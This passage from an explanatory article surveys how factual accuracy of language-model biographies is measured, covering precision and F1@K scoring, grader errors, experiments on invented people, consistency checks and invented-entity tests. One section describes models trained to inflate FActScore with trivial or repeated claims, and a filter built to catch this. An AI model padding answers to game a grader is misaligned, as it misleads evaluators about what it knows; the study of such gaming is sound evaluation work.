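Precision fell by 4 to 7 points for the five models that wrote at length, and the original Llama dropped from second place to fifth. The true effect may be smaller, because the relevance filter removed many claims that belonged in a biography. Two of the researchers checked a sample of its labels by hand. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 99% of the "relevant" labels but only 55% of the "irrelevant" ones.

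### Web search or Wikipedia

Amatya and colleagues checked the claims again, using each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web. The original Llama's precision fell from 35% to 14%, and the other models that wrote at length also lost about twenty points. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported, while web search had supported nearly all the claims that Wikipedia did. FactGRPO and FLAME moved from slightly below the original Llama to above it, though only FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant.

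Some of this fall may come from errors in the Wikipedia check, which used short passages instead of whole articles. When the two human checkers agreed on a claim, the Wikipedia check gave the same result 78% of the time.

*Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) tested the same Llama model on 183 biographies and reported a precision of 8%. It also used Wikipedia, but with biographies of different people, a different search and longer answers. The model has therefore scored 35%, 14% and 8% on requests for biographies, and none of these figures implies that the rest of its claims were false. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims from several kinds of text against search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted only nine (3%) and left the other 42% undecided, which VeriScore counts as unsupported.

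### Combining precision with length

FAITH has the highest precision in the table because its answers to requests for biographies average three words. Many contain no claims, and VeriScore gives these a precision of zero, whereas FActScore leaves out people whom a model declines to describe. On a separate set of general factual requests, FAITH's precision was 10% when answers without claims counted as zero and 78% when they were excluded.

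In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues proposed a score that also takes account of how much a model writes. For a text with T claims, of which S have support:

precision P = S/T

recall R = S/K, or 1 if S is greater than K

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

K is the number of supported claims that the tester expects from a full answer. Take two biographies of Marit Eikhaugen, with K set to 20:

| | Short biography | Long biography |
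|---|---|---|
| Claims | 4 | 30 |
| Supported claims | 4 | 21 |
| Precision | 100% | 70% |
| Recall | 20% | 100% |
| F1@20 | 0.33 | 0.82 |

The short biography ranks first by precision and the long one by F1@20. A reader who wants to learn about Eikhaugen will probably prefer the long one, but someone who plans to copy a single date may not.

The two measures also reward different behaviour. Once a model has written a few safe claims, any further claim that might be wrong lowers its expected precision. F1@K behaves more like the F-score for SimpleQA. It simplifies to 2S/(T + K) as long as S is no greater than K, so adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. For the short biography, that threshold is 17%, so a guess with a 20% chance of being supported would raise the score on average.

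Testers usually set K to the median number of claims in the answers they are comparing, so a model's score depends on which other models are in the test. When Amatya and colleagues raised K from 5 to 29, the original Llama's score on the same biographies fell from 0.44 to 0.33, but the order of the six models stayed the same. With K at 20 and irrelevant claims removed, FactGRPO scored 0.342 against the original Llama's 0.325. This small lead was statistically significant, but it was no longer significant when K was 23.

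F1@K also favours long answers. Song and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3.5, one that wrote about 16 sentences per answer and one that wrote about nine. With K at 26, the wordier version scored 46 out of 100 on biographies and the other scored 38. Song and colleagues doubt that longer answers are always better.

The recall in this formula only roughly approximates factual recall, because it counts supported claims regardless of which facts they cover. The answer about Diego Suarez would get full recall if it contained twenty true statements about garden designers.

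### Weighting facts by importance

Measuring factual recall directly requires a list of facts that the biography should contain. Jafari and colleagues had a language model extract these lists from retrieved Wikipedia passages, averaging 11 facts per person. Of the six models they tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite covered the most facts, at 10.9%, and a small Qwen model covered the fewest, at 3.0%.

A plain count gives a person's profession and the name of a school equal weight. Jafari and colleagues therefore had a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the request and for salience, meaning how central it is to the subject. They rescaled both ratings to a range of 0 to 1 and added them to get the fact's weight. Weighted recall is the total weight of the facts the text covers, divided by the total weight of all the facts.

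The table gives invented ratings for four facts about Eikhaugen, two of which the chatbot's paragraph got right.

| Fact | Relevance | Salience | Weight | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studied cold-water corals | 5 | 5 | 2.00 | Yes |
| Took her doctorate in Gothenburg | 5 | 4 | 1.75 | No |
| Was born in 1948 | 4 | 3 | 1.25 | Yes |
| Name of her supervisor | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | No |

The paragraph's plain recall is 50%, and its weighted recall is 3.25/5.75, or 57%. Jafari and colleagues found that real models also did better on the few most important facts than on the full list. But the two ratings overlap more than their definitions suggest, because the instructions for rating salience also include how important a sentence is for answering the request.

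Precision can hide an error in an important fact. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions and then remove or falsify the most important information in each answer. In one case, it changed the Apache leader Geronimo's tribe to the Sioux. On open-ended requests, which included 500 biographies, the average FActScore stayed at 83.6% when the key information was missing and fell only to 78.8% when it was false.

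Counting only the claims that GPT-4o had labelled vital helped much more with single-answer questions, where false key information lowered precision by 24 points, than with open-ended requests, where it lowered precision by seven. Open-ended answers had 11 vital claims on average, so one error made less difference. Wanner and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether a person's occupation, achievements or birthplace matters most in a biography.

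Weighting facts by importance suits a reader, but it can mislead somebody who wants to find out what a model knows. The name of Eikhaugen's supervisor has the lowest weight in the table, but it is the hardest of the four facts to guess, so a correct answer would be the best evidence that the model had learned something about her.

### Trivial and repeated claims

A model can raise its precision by writing things that are true of almost anybody. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote a few sample biographies full of obvious statements, and others that repeated the same easy facts in different words. They used these to generate examples for training Mistral-7B, a small open model, and GPT-2, a much weaker one from 2019. Mistral-7B's ordinary biographies had a FActScore of 54%. The score rose to 83% when it was trained to write trivial claims and to 78% when it was trained to repeat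 itself.

GPT-2 scored 82% with trivial claims, although it has learned very little about most people. It scored only 35% with repetition, probably because a model has to get at least one fact about a person right before repeating that fact can raise its score.

Jiang and colleagues built a filter called Core that removes redundant or trivial claims before the grader sees them. If one claim implies another, Core keeps at most one of the two. Without it, the sentence "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969" might yield four supported claims, ending with "Michael Collins was a pilot". Core chooses between overlapping claims by estimating how surprising each would be to somebody who knew only generalities, such as that the subject is a person who exists. It discards claims that follow from these generalities and keeps the combination with the greatest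 total surprise.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |

Models may also pad their answers without being trained to write obvious statements. For each model that wrote at length, Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in 178 to 223 of its 490 biographies. VeriScore also counted "Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader" twice, the second time with "an" in place of "a".

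Surprise, as Core defines it, suits a test of knowledge better than importance does. But Core removes only claims that would be true of nearly everyone, so it keeps claims that a model could guess from a name. For example, it would keep "Marit Eikhaugen is Norwegian", because being a person does not imply being Norwegian.

### Several people in one biography

A biography made up of specific, relevant and true claims can still be false as a whole. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* gives an example in which a Llama model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to an American football figure of the same name. Wikipedia supports each claim for one man or the other, so the biography has a FActScore of 100%.

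Chiang and Lee, who wrote the paper, proposed a corrected score called D-FActScore. A checker first groups the claims that a reader with no outside knowledge would take to be about the same person. The checker then matches each group to the person in Wikipedia who fits it best, and compares every claim in the group with that person's article alone. All the claims about Hanley form one group, so either the birth date or the death date must fail the check. If a text makes clear that it describes two Dick Hanleys, its claims form two groups and its score doesn't drop.

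Human annotators scored 100 texts by each of three models under both rules. The models wrote each text in response to a request for a biography of someone whose name several people share.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu-2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% |

The corrected scoring reversed the ranking of Llama and Tulu. Llama copied more sentences from its sources, which made its individual claims accurate, but Tulu mixed up different people less often. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person.

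These models were given Wikipedia passages, so the scores don't measure how often models merge people when they write from memory. The automatic version of the corrected score missed some of the mixing and gave Llama 86.4% on the same texts. Applying the method to somebody like Marit Eikhaugen would be even harder, because it needs a source that already separates people who share a name. If a biologist and a historian are both called Marit Eikhaugen, it may not be clear which of them a web page describes.

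### Errors by the grader

We can't infer much about the accuracy of an average score from the 75% agreement between OpenAI's grader and people. Suppose people accept 60 of 100 claims and a grader disagrees with them on 25. The measured precision is 85% if the grader wrongly accepts all 25, but 35% if it wrongly rejects them all.

Human checkers also disagree with each other. The two checkers in the study by Amatya and colleagues agreed on 78% of claims. When three people each checked the same 50 claims for Song and colleagues, all three agreed on 82%. So some of the disagreement that OpenAI found would probably remain if a careful person replaced the grader.

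OpenAI replied that its grader caught more real errors than the people did. This is plausible, since a model with a web browser can look up every claim without getting tired. But OpenAI was judging its own grader, and it doesn't report how many disagreements it inspected.

VeriScore erred in a different direction, by rejecting many claims that the evidence supported. Where the two human checkers agreed, they confirmed 97% of its "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. VeriScore found web support for 12.0 of the original Llama's 27.6 claims per biography, or 43%. (The 35% in the first table averages the percentages for each biography, so short and long ones count equally.) If the checkers' rates applied to all of these claims, the true share with support would be about 62%. This estimate is rough because the rates come from a small sample with equal numbers of relevant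 and irrelevant claims, and leave out the claims on which the checkers disagreed.

Errors can also arise before grading, when the scorer extracts claims from an answer. Amatya and colleagues ran the scoring twice on the same answers, and the two runs extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers.

### What a precision score can support

A precision score is most useful for comparing models whose biographies cover the same people, are similar in length and were checked the same way. KnowRL wrote about as much as the original Llama and had significantly lower precision under all three methods (all claims, relevant claims only, and Wikipedia as the source), so it is reasonable to conclude that its biographies contain a larger share of unsupported claims. The difference between the original Llama and FLAME is much less informative because it is only about one point, and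 which model scores higher depends on the method.

A ranking that stays the same under every scoring method can still mislead if the models write very different amounts. FAITH came first on precision under all three methods, but its F1@20 was only 0.04 once irrelevant claims were removed. Amatya and colleagues, like Min and colleagues, recommend publishing the number of claims and the abstention rate next to any such score.

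Precision is much weaker evidence of what a model knows. GPT-2 reached 82% with statements that apply to almost anyone, and the answer about Diego Suarez scored above 93% after a disclaimer that the model might know nothing about him. For a biography of Eikhaugen, a score of 70% would mean only that the grader found support for 70% of the claims. The other 30% could still be true, and the model might have learned nothing about her.

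## Training experiments with invented people

A chatbot's biography of Marit Eikhaugen is hard to interpret, partly because outsiders can't check what the chatbot's training text contained about her. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing people, writing their biographies and training a model on them. They then know which facts about these people were in the training text, so when the model gets a fact wrong, they can tell whether the fact was missing from the text or was there and the model failed to produce it.

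For *FAME*, Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues (2025) created biographies of 1,000 fictional actors, with 20 facts each, to test methods of making a model forget a person. They point out that with real people, a tester could not tell whether the model had forgotten a fact or never learned it.

Experiments with invented people also have an exact guessing baseline, which PersonQA and FActScore lack. If researchers draw each birthplace at random from 200 cities, the person's name and occupation give no clue to it, and a guess has a 1 in 200 chance of being right.

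### Reciting a biography without being able to answer questions

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people. Each had a birth date, a birth city, a university, a main subject, an employer and a city of work. Anya Briar Forger, for example, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. Allen-Zhu and Li drew every detail at random except the city of work, which depended on the employer. In the simplest version, each person had one biography of six stock sentences, always in the same order.

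After 540 training passes through these biographies, a small GPT-2-type model could predict the first token of a detail more than 99% of the time when given the text before it. Calderon and colleagues used a similar test to decide whether a model had stored a fact.

Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) with questions and answers about half of the people. One question was "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They tested it on the same questions about the other half, whose biographies it could also recite. It got only 9.7% right on average, and two easy details account for part of that score. The model gave 33% of the birth dates correctly, probably because the birth date always came straight after the name, and "New York" is the right city of work for 13.7% of the employers. A model more than five times as large also failed,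 after 1,350 passes through the biographies.

The result changed completely when Allen-Zhu and Li varied the biographies:

| Biographies of each person | Right answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, all in the fixed order | 41% |
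| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

When the facts in a biography always come in the same order, a model can learn Forger's employer as the company that follows a certain date, town, university and subject, without connecting it to her name. A question that gives only her name then lacks the cues the model learned. Presenting the facts in several random orders prevents this shortcut. Allen-Zhu and Li confirmed the explanation by using probes to read the employer from the model's internal state right after the name, which worked only if the biographies had varied.

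Mixing the questions about half of the people in with the biographies, instead of training on them afterwards, also helped. The model then correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though each person still had only one biography. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) repeated this comparison with 10,000 invented people and also concluded that mixed training teaches knowledge, while two-stage training encourages memorisation.

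Allen-Zhu and Li's second change was to add another 100,000 people, whom they call celebrities, with five varied biographies each. Accuracy on the people with only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their own biographies had not changed. A model trained on many varied pages about other scientists might therefore be able to answer questions about Eikhaugen even if its training data included only one page about her. General text from books and Wikipedia did not have this effect, so the pages about other scientists probably need to resemble hers.

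Guessing would get most of these details right 1% of the time or less, so the model had certainly stored information about the individuals. But it could produce that information only by continuing text it had learned, so it did not know the facts in the sense of being able to state them in different words. A model could write a correct paragraph about Eikhaugen by reciting text in the same way. If it answers a question about her incorrectly, its weights may still store the fact.

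### Facts learned in one direction

Even the shuffled biographies gave the person's name before the details. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested questions that reverse this order. They used GPT-4 to invent people such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", and fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about them. The name always came before the description for 30 people and after it for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings.

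| Order in training | Right when the question keeps the order | Right when the question reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% figure is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. For reversed questions, the model gave the right name no higher probability than the name of another invented person picked at random. Larger models, more data and extra examples of people described in both orders made no difference. Varied wording didn't help either, because every version of a sentence kept the same order.

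GPT-4 can reverse such a fact when the sentence is in the prompt, so the failure comes from what the model learns from the fact in training, not from an inability to infer one statement from the other. Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of..." adjusts the weights to predict the film from the name, but doesn't require the model to predict the name from the film.

Berglund and colleagues also tested for the effect with facts about real people. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it identified them 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they asked for the child of each parent, GPT-4 succeeded for only 33% of the pairs, even though it needed just one right answer in ten tries. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Cruise when asked for her son.

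This second test is less conclusive, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training text. GPT-4 may also have declined to answer some questions because OpenAI had trained it to protect people's privacy. Privacy training can't be the whole explanation, since early Llama models without it were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

Later researchers found several ways to reduce the effect. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, got about 80% on a task where Llama got 0%. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both normal and reversed word order, keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe an even simpler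 remedy in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. They added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data, which raised the accuracy of a model with a billion weights from almost zero to 50%.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared training methods that reduce the effect. They found that a method works only if it trains the model to predict the person, and that the model then seems to store the two directions as separate entries rather than as one fact it can use both ways. If so, a model that can state where Eikhaugen took her doctorate may still be unable to name her from a description of her thesis, unless its training covered that direction.

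Reversed questions can test a model's knowledge, but only if the reversal is fair. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping the two halves of a fact does not always produce a valid question. Many people have taken doctorates in Gothenburg, so a model that can't answer "Who took a doctorate in Gothenburg?" with Eikhaugen's name has not made an error.

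### When models become confident about people they have never read about

A model usually also answers questions about people who were not in its training text. Zucchet and colleagues examined when during training these answers become confident. Their standard model was very small, with 44 million weights, and learned about 64,000 invented people from biographies whose wording and order changed every time. They tested it on each person with sentence patterns it had not seen used for that person.

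The model first learned how common each birthplace and employer was. It then went through a long plateau before learning which ones belonged to which person. During the plateau, its predictions were no better than guesses based only on those frequencies. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Zucchet and colleagues found that the model was developing its attention patterns during this time, which determine how much it draws on each earlier word. When they gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared.

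The researchers also tested the model on 16,000 people it had never read about. During the plateau, it correctly spread its probability over the 800 possible birthplaces for these people. But at about the time it began to learn about individuals, it started to favour particular wrong answers for them.

This finding is based on the loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. If the model gives each of 800 cities the same probability, its loss is ln 800, or about 6.7. If it instead puts 50% on one city, chosen without any information, and divides the rest equally, its choice will nearly always be wrong and its average loss rises to about 7.4. A loss above the loss from guessing evenly therefore shows that a model is more confident than its information justifies.

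The model's confidence became a less reliable warning of error, but the model didn't give more wrong answers about strangers than before. If it had been forced to name a city during the plateau, it would also have been wrong 799 times in 800. It was still less confident about strangers than about people it had learned about, so a system could use that difference to detect some of these errors. How well this would work in a model trained on text about millions of people is an open question.

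### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Developers fine-tune chatbots on answers that may contain facts the chatbots did not learn in pretraining. If a chatbot is trained to write a detailed biography of somebody it has no information about, it may learn to do the same for other people.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found good evidence for this with the small model Llama 2 7B. They fine-tuned it on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. For familiar questions, the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters, but for unfamiliar ones, half were B and half were C. The model learned this split as its default for questions it couldn't answer, so the less familiar the subject of a new question, the closer it came to choosing B half of the time and C the other half.

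The default can also be to abstain. In a second experiment, with trivia questions, Kang and colleagues tried three sets of training answers. When every question came with the right answer, the model gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar questions came with "I don't know", the model abstained more often on unfamiliar questions. When the same number of "I don't know" answers were assigned at random, it abstained equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. So developers need to consider which questions they pair with "I don't know", as well as how many.

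Kang and colleagues applied this to biographies using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training reinforces those that a second model, the reward model, scores highly. A reward model that gives high scores to claims about obscure people without being able to check them encourages invention, so they trained a cautious one that tended to give such claims low scores. Measured with FActScore, the share of supported claims was 47% after ordinary fine-tuning, 53% with a standard reward model and 64% with the cautious one. Biographies from the model trained with the cautious one contained about as many true claims as the others, or more, so the improvement did not come from leaving true claims out.

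Training on unfamiliar facts can also make a model worse at questions it could answer before. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S. They used real facts because they worried that invented ones might behave differently. They asked the model each question 170 times and classed a fact as unknown if it never answered correctly. Some of these facts may still have been stored in the weights, like the biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li's model could recite but not use.

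The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it did learn them, its accuracy on other questions fell, roughly according to this formula:

accuracy in % ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of all training examples that are known facts the model has learned to answer in fine-tuning, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half of the examples are unknown, learning them all lowers accuracy by about four points. The drop was much larger when all of the examples were unknown, with accuracy on the facts the model had known best at 96% after a short period of fine-tuning and 56% after a long one.

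Stopping early avoided most of the harm, and so did replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". With half of the examples unknown, Gekhman and colleagues compared the replaced answers with the original ones:

| Share of all test questions | Original answers | "I don't know" for unknown facts |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 43% | 36% |
| Wrong | 57% | 22% |
| Abstained | 0% | 41% |

The percentages in the last column follow from the published figures. Per hundred questions, the model gave about seven fewer right answers and about 35 fewer wrong ones.

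Researchers disagree about why learning new facts makes a model worse at recalling old ones. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns a general habit of giving answers it has no basis for. They found that training on one kind of question, such as where a place is, also harmed answers to others, such as who founded a company. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) instead attributes the harm to forgetting. After a model learned that an invented place called Bergadena is in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the new place had a meaningless code for a name, the model made no such mistakes, even after learning many new facts. A general habit of guessing should have caused mistakes in both cases, so this result favours the explanation that similar names interfere with each other.

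Zucchet and colleagues also found that when they fine-tuned their model on new people, it lost much of what it had learned about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Fine-tuning it on people who had appeared rarely in the original training did not cause this sudden loss and raised its accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70%.

Both explanations may be right, because Kang and colleagues studied questions that the model could never answer, while the evidence for forgetting concerns facts that a model had already learned. *PRISM* (2026) describes research by Ghosal and colleagues in which fine-tuning on poorly stored facts led models to ignore details specific to a person and give generic answers, although they had stored the relevant fact. Such a model might say that Eikhaugen earned her doctorate in Bergen because it has learned to rely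 on her nationality and profession, even though its weights store the fact that she earned it in Gothenburg.

### Small models and uniform biographies

Most of these models are tiny compared with those behind current chatbots, and real biographies are not lists of stock sentences. *FictionalQA* (2025) criticises fill-in-the-blank templates as artificial and formulaic, and instead offers invented facts in the styles of ordinary web pages. Details about real people are also related to each other, but researchers deliberately removed such connections in most of the experiments. This lets them tell knowledge from guessing, but their results can't show how many of a chatbot's right answers are good guesses. *Hubble* (2025) comes closer to real life by choosing each invented person's name, birthplace and university to suit their nationality.

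Chatbots probably fail to answer questions about a biography less often than the models in Allen-Zhu and Li's simplest experiment did. The web describes well-known people in many wordings and orders, and *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) notes that developers now rephrase fact-rich texts several times for training. Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results from a follow-up with up to 20 million people and a billion weights, but a model of that size is still small.

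A test at a larger scale gave much smaller gains. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an attempt to improve an 80-billion-weight model's factual knowledge by adding varied versions of its training texts. Several methods worked in small experiments, but the gains were no longer statistically significant when the developers combined the methods or applied them at a larger scale. Extending the approach to a broader collection of web documents added about three percentage points on one set of questions, compared with the rise from 9.7% to 96.6% for the invented people. The gains were probably smaller because the original texts already described many of the facts in several ways. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about somebody like Eikhaugen, who may appear on only one page.

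Tests of current models give better evidence that a failure to answer doesn't prove a fact is absent. Calderon and colleagues compared the answers models gave immediately with those they gave after writing out their reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had stored but could not recall directly. It produced only 5–15% of the facts they had not stored, so better guessing can't explain most of the improvement. Reasoning also helped more where recall was weaker. It added 20 points on obscure facts and 11 on popular ones for Gemini 3 Pro, and 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones for GPT-5. A chatbot that immediately gives Bergen as Eikhaugen's university might therefore correctly name Gothenburg if it reasons first.

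## Questions that tell knowledge from guessing

Outsiders can't train a commercial chatbot on invented people, but they can question it in several ways. When a tester repeats a question, puts another name in it or offers a choice of answers, a model that has learned about Marit Eikhaugen should behave differently from one that is guessing. Each of these tests can fail in a different way, so several together are more informative than any one.

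### Asking the same question again

A chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so its answer can change from one chat to the next. If it has learned that Eikhaugen was born in 1948, it should keep giving that year, but if it is guessing, it will probably give several different years. A tester can check this by asking the same question in several chats, even without knowing the right answer.

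In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had GPT-3 write a Wikipedia-style passage about each of 238 subjects, most of them people, and then 20 more passages on each subject with more randomness in the choice of words. In the most accurate version of their method, a language model judges whether each of the 20 passages supports each sentence of the original. A sentence's score is the share of the 20 that don't support it. If only five support the sentence about Eikhaugen's doctorate in Bergen, it scores 0.75, which suggests the model was guessing.

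Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 original sentences. A random ranking would therefore score 73 out of 100 on a measure of how well a method ranks false sentences ahead of true ones, and SelfCheckGPT scored 93. SelfCheckGPT was less reliable at finding accurate sentences, scoring 67 against 27 for a random ranking, so a sentence that passes the check may still be wrong. The average score of a passage correlated at 0.78 with the annotators' ratings, and checking against the opening of the real Wikipedia article raised this only to 0.86. Four extra passages worked almost as well as 20, so a patient reader could do a rough version of the check by hand.

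The subjects came from the longest fifth of the articles, which excluded very obscure people. SelfCheckGPT also scores whole sentences, a weakness that *FactSelfCheck* (2025) avoids by comparing individual facts across the passages. And it may not work outside biographies. *SelfCheck-Eval* (2025) reports that one version's score for ranking passages fell from 74 on the biographies to 5 on competition mathematics.

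Answers can differ in wording but agree in meaning, as "1948" and "She was born in 1948" do. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group the answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. They collect about ten answers to a question, and a language model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, then in the simplest version:

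semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose a chatbot is asked for Eikhaugen's birth year ten times and answers 1948 six times, 1946 twice and 1951 twice. The entropy of these answers is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 0.95 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Ten identical answers would give 0, and ten different years would give ln 10, or about 2.3.

Farquhar and colleagues tried this with six open models on five sets of short questions. A random wrong answer had higher entropy than a random right one about 79% of the time. With entropy calculated from exact wordings, the figure was 69%.

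Biographies need an extra step, because a second biography may cover different facts. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but no extensive biographies online. The researchers split these into 150 claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times. With the original claim, that makes four answers, whose entropy is 0 if they all agree, 0.56 if one differs and 1.39 if all four differ. Averaging the entropy over a claim's questions detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether the claim was likely to be true. But the test was small, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

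The grouping can also cause false alarms. A Llama model sometimes dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, and the method treated these as different answers. A tester who asks for Eikhaugen's date of birth should therefore say whether a year is enough.

### When every answer is the same and wrong

When a model guesses, its answers vary only if several have similar probabilities. If it answers Bergen half of the time and is asked ten times, all ten answers will be Bergen in about one of every 1,000 such sets. If it answers Bergen 95% of the time, this will happen in about 60% of sets. Ten identical answers are therefore weak evidence of knowledge when a name or profession makes one answer very likely. Even with arbitrary facts, a model may settle on one wrong answer. The small model that Zucchet and colleagues trained favoured particular birthplaces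 for people it had never read about.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted the errors that models repeat on trivia and science questions. They called an error consistent if a model gave the same wrong answer all 16 times it was asked, once always choosing the most probable word and 15 times with some randomness. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many consistent errors or slightly more. Checking whether a model's answer changes when a question is repeated would therefore miss a larger share of the larger models' errors.

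In four models, semantic entropy ranked inconsistent errors as less certain than right answers 82–92% of the time. For consistent errors the figure was 36–54%, where 50% is chance. Some failure of this kind was inevitable, because an answer that never changes has an entropy of zero whether it is right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not cover these errors, and Farquhar made the same point in the University of Oxford's announcement of the research (2024).

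The number of consistent errors depends on how randomly the model picks its words. Tan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, a setting that squares the probabilities of the possible next words and rescales them. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer a probability of 90% and another 10%, and the two differ in a single word. At that temperature, it would give the first answer in all 15 samples 83% of the time. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, it would do so 21% of the time. Some of the consistent errors would probably have varied at a higher temperature.

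Asking a second model the same question can help. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made only 9.6% of the errors that Qwen2.5-14B consistently made. But models may agree more often on details that fit a typical career, such as the research grant that three of them wrongly attributed to Monperrus.

### People who do not exist

A tester can also ask a chatbot for a biography of somebody who doesn't exist, such as "the Norwegian marine biologist Solveig Brattmyr", a made-up name. Any life story it writes is an invention. If it writes one as readily as it writes about Eikhaugen, the mere existence of its biography of Eikhaugen is no evidence that it has learned anything about her.

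*PhantomBench* is the most extensive recent test of this kind, with 62,411 invented terms and names. Jung and Gonen created them by recombining parts of real names and keeping only the results with no exact match in 3.4 billion documents. The table shows how often models answered instead of abstaining when asked about invented events, creative works and places.

| Model | "Does it exist?" | "What is it?" | "When?" | "Where?" |
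|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9% | 31% | 14% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14% | 38% | 26% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium reasoning | 4% | 58% | 38% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |

Models rarely said that an invented thing existed when asked directly, but many described it when the question took its existence for granted. For example, Gemma 3 placed an invented "Delta Air train crash" in North Tarrytown, New York. A request to "write a biography of" someone also takes the person's existence for granted, so a tester should ask separately whether the model has any information about that person.

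Llama 3.1 8B did best partly because it was cautious in general. The models that abstained most on invented things also tended to abstain more on common real ones. A tester should therefore include a question about a well-documented scientist, to check that the chatbot doesn't decline every question about a person. Even when a model declines a question, the rest of its answer may be unreliable. Jung and Gonen checked 64 such answers and found false information about related subjects in 17% of them.

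These rates don't apply directly to biographies, because *PhantomBench* contains no people. Across 64 combinations of model and question type, abstention on invented things correlated at 0.78 with abstention on rare real things and at 0.31 with abstention on common ones. This makes it plausible, though unproven, that an invented scientist is a good stand-in for an obscure real one.

Staufer and Morehouse included people in their audit of eight models. They scored how strongly each model links details to a name, and in all eight the score separated famous people from invented ones. But a minor scientist like Eikhaugen falls somewhere between these two extremes.

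The invented names must not appear in the training text. Bang and colleagues had language models invent names for businesses, events and products, and discarded any that a web search found. The same check works for people. *Probing LLM Hallucination from Within* (2024) instead took real people a model seemed to know little about and gave them random wrong professions. This is less safe, because the model may know someone else with that name and profession.

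### The true detail among near misses

A model that can't name Eikhaugen's university may still recognise it in a list. A tester can offer Bergen, Oslo, Trondheim and Gothenburg, in a different order each time, and see whether the model picks Gothenburg. If a model is guessing and finds all four equally likely, it will be right a quarter of the time. It would correctly answer all of five such questions about different details about once in 1,000 tries, provided that no answer gives a clue to another.

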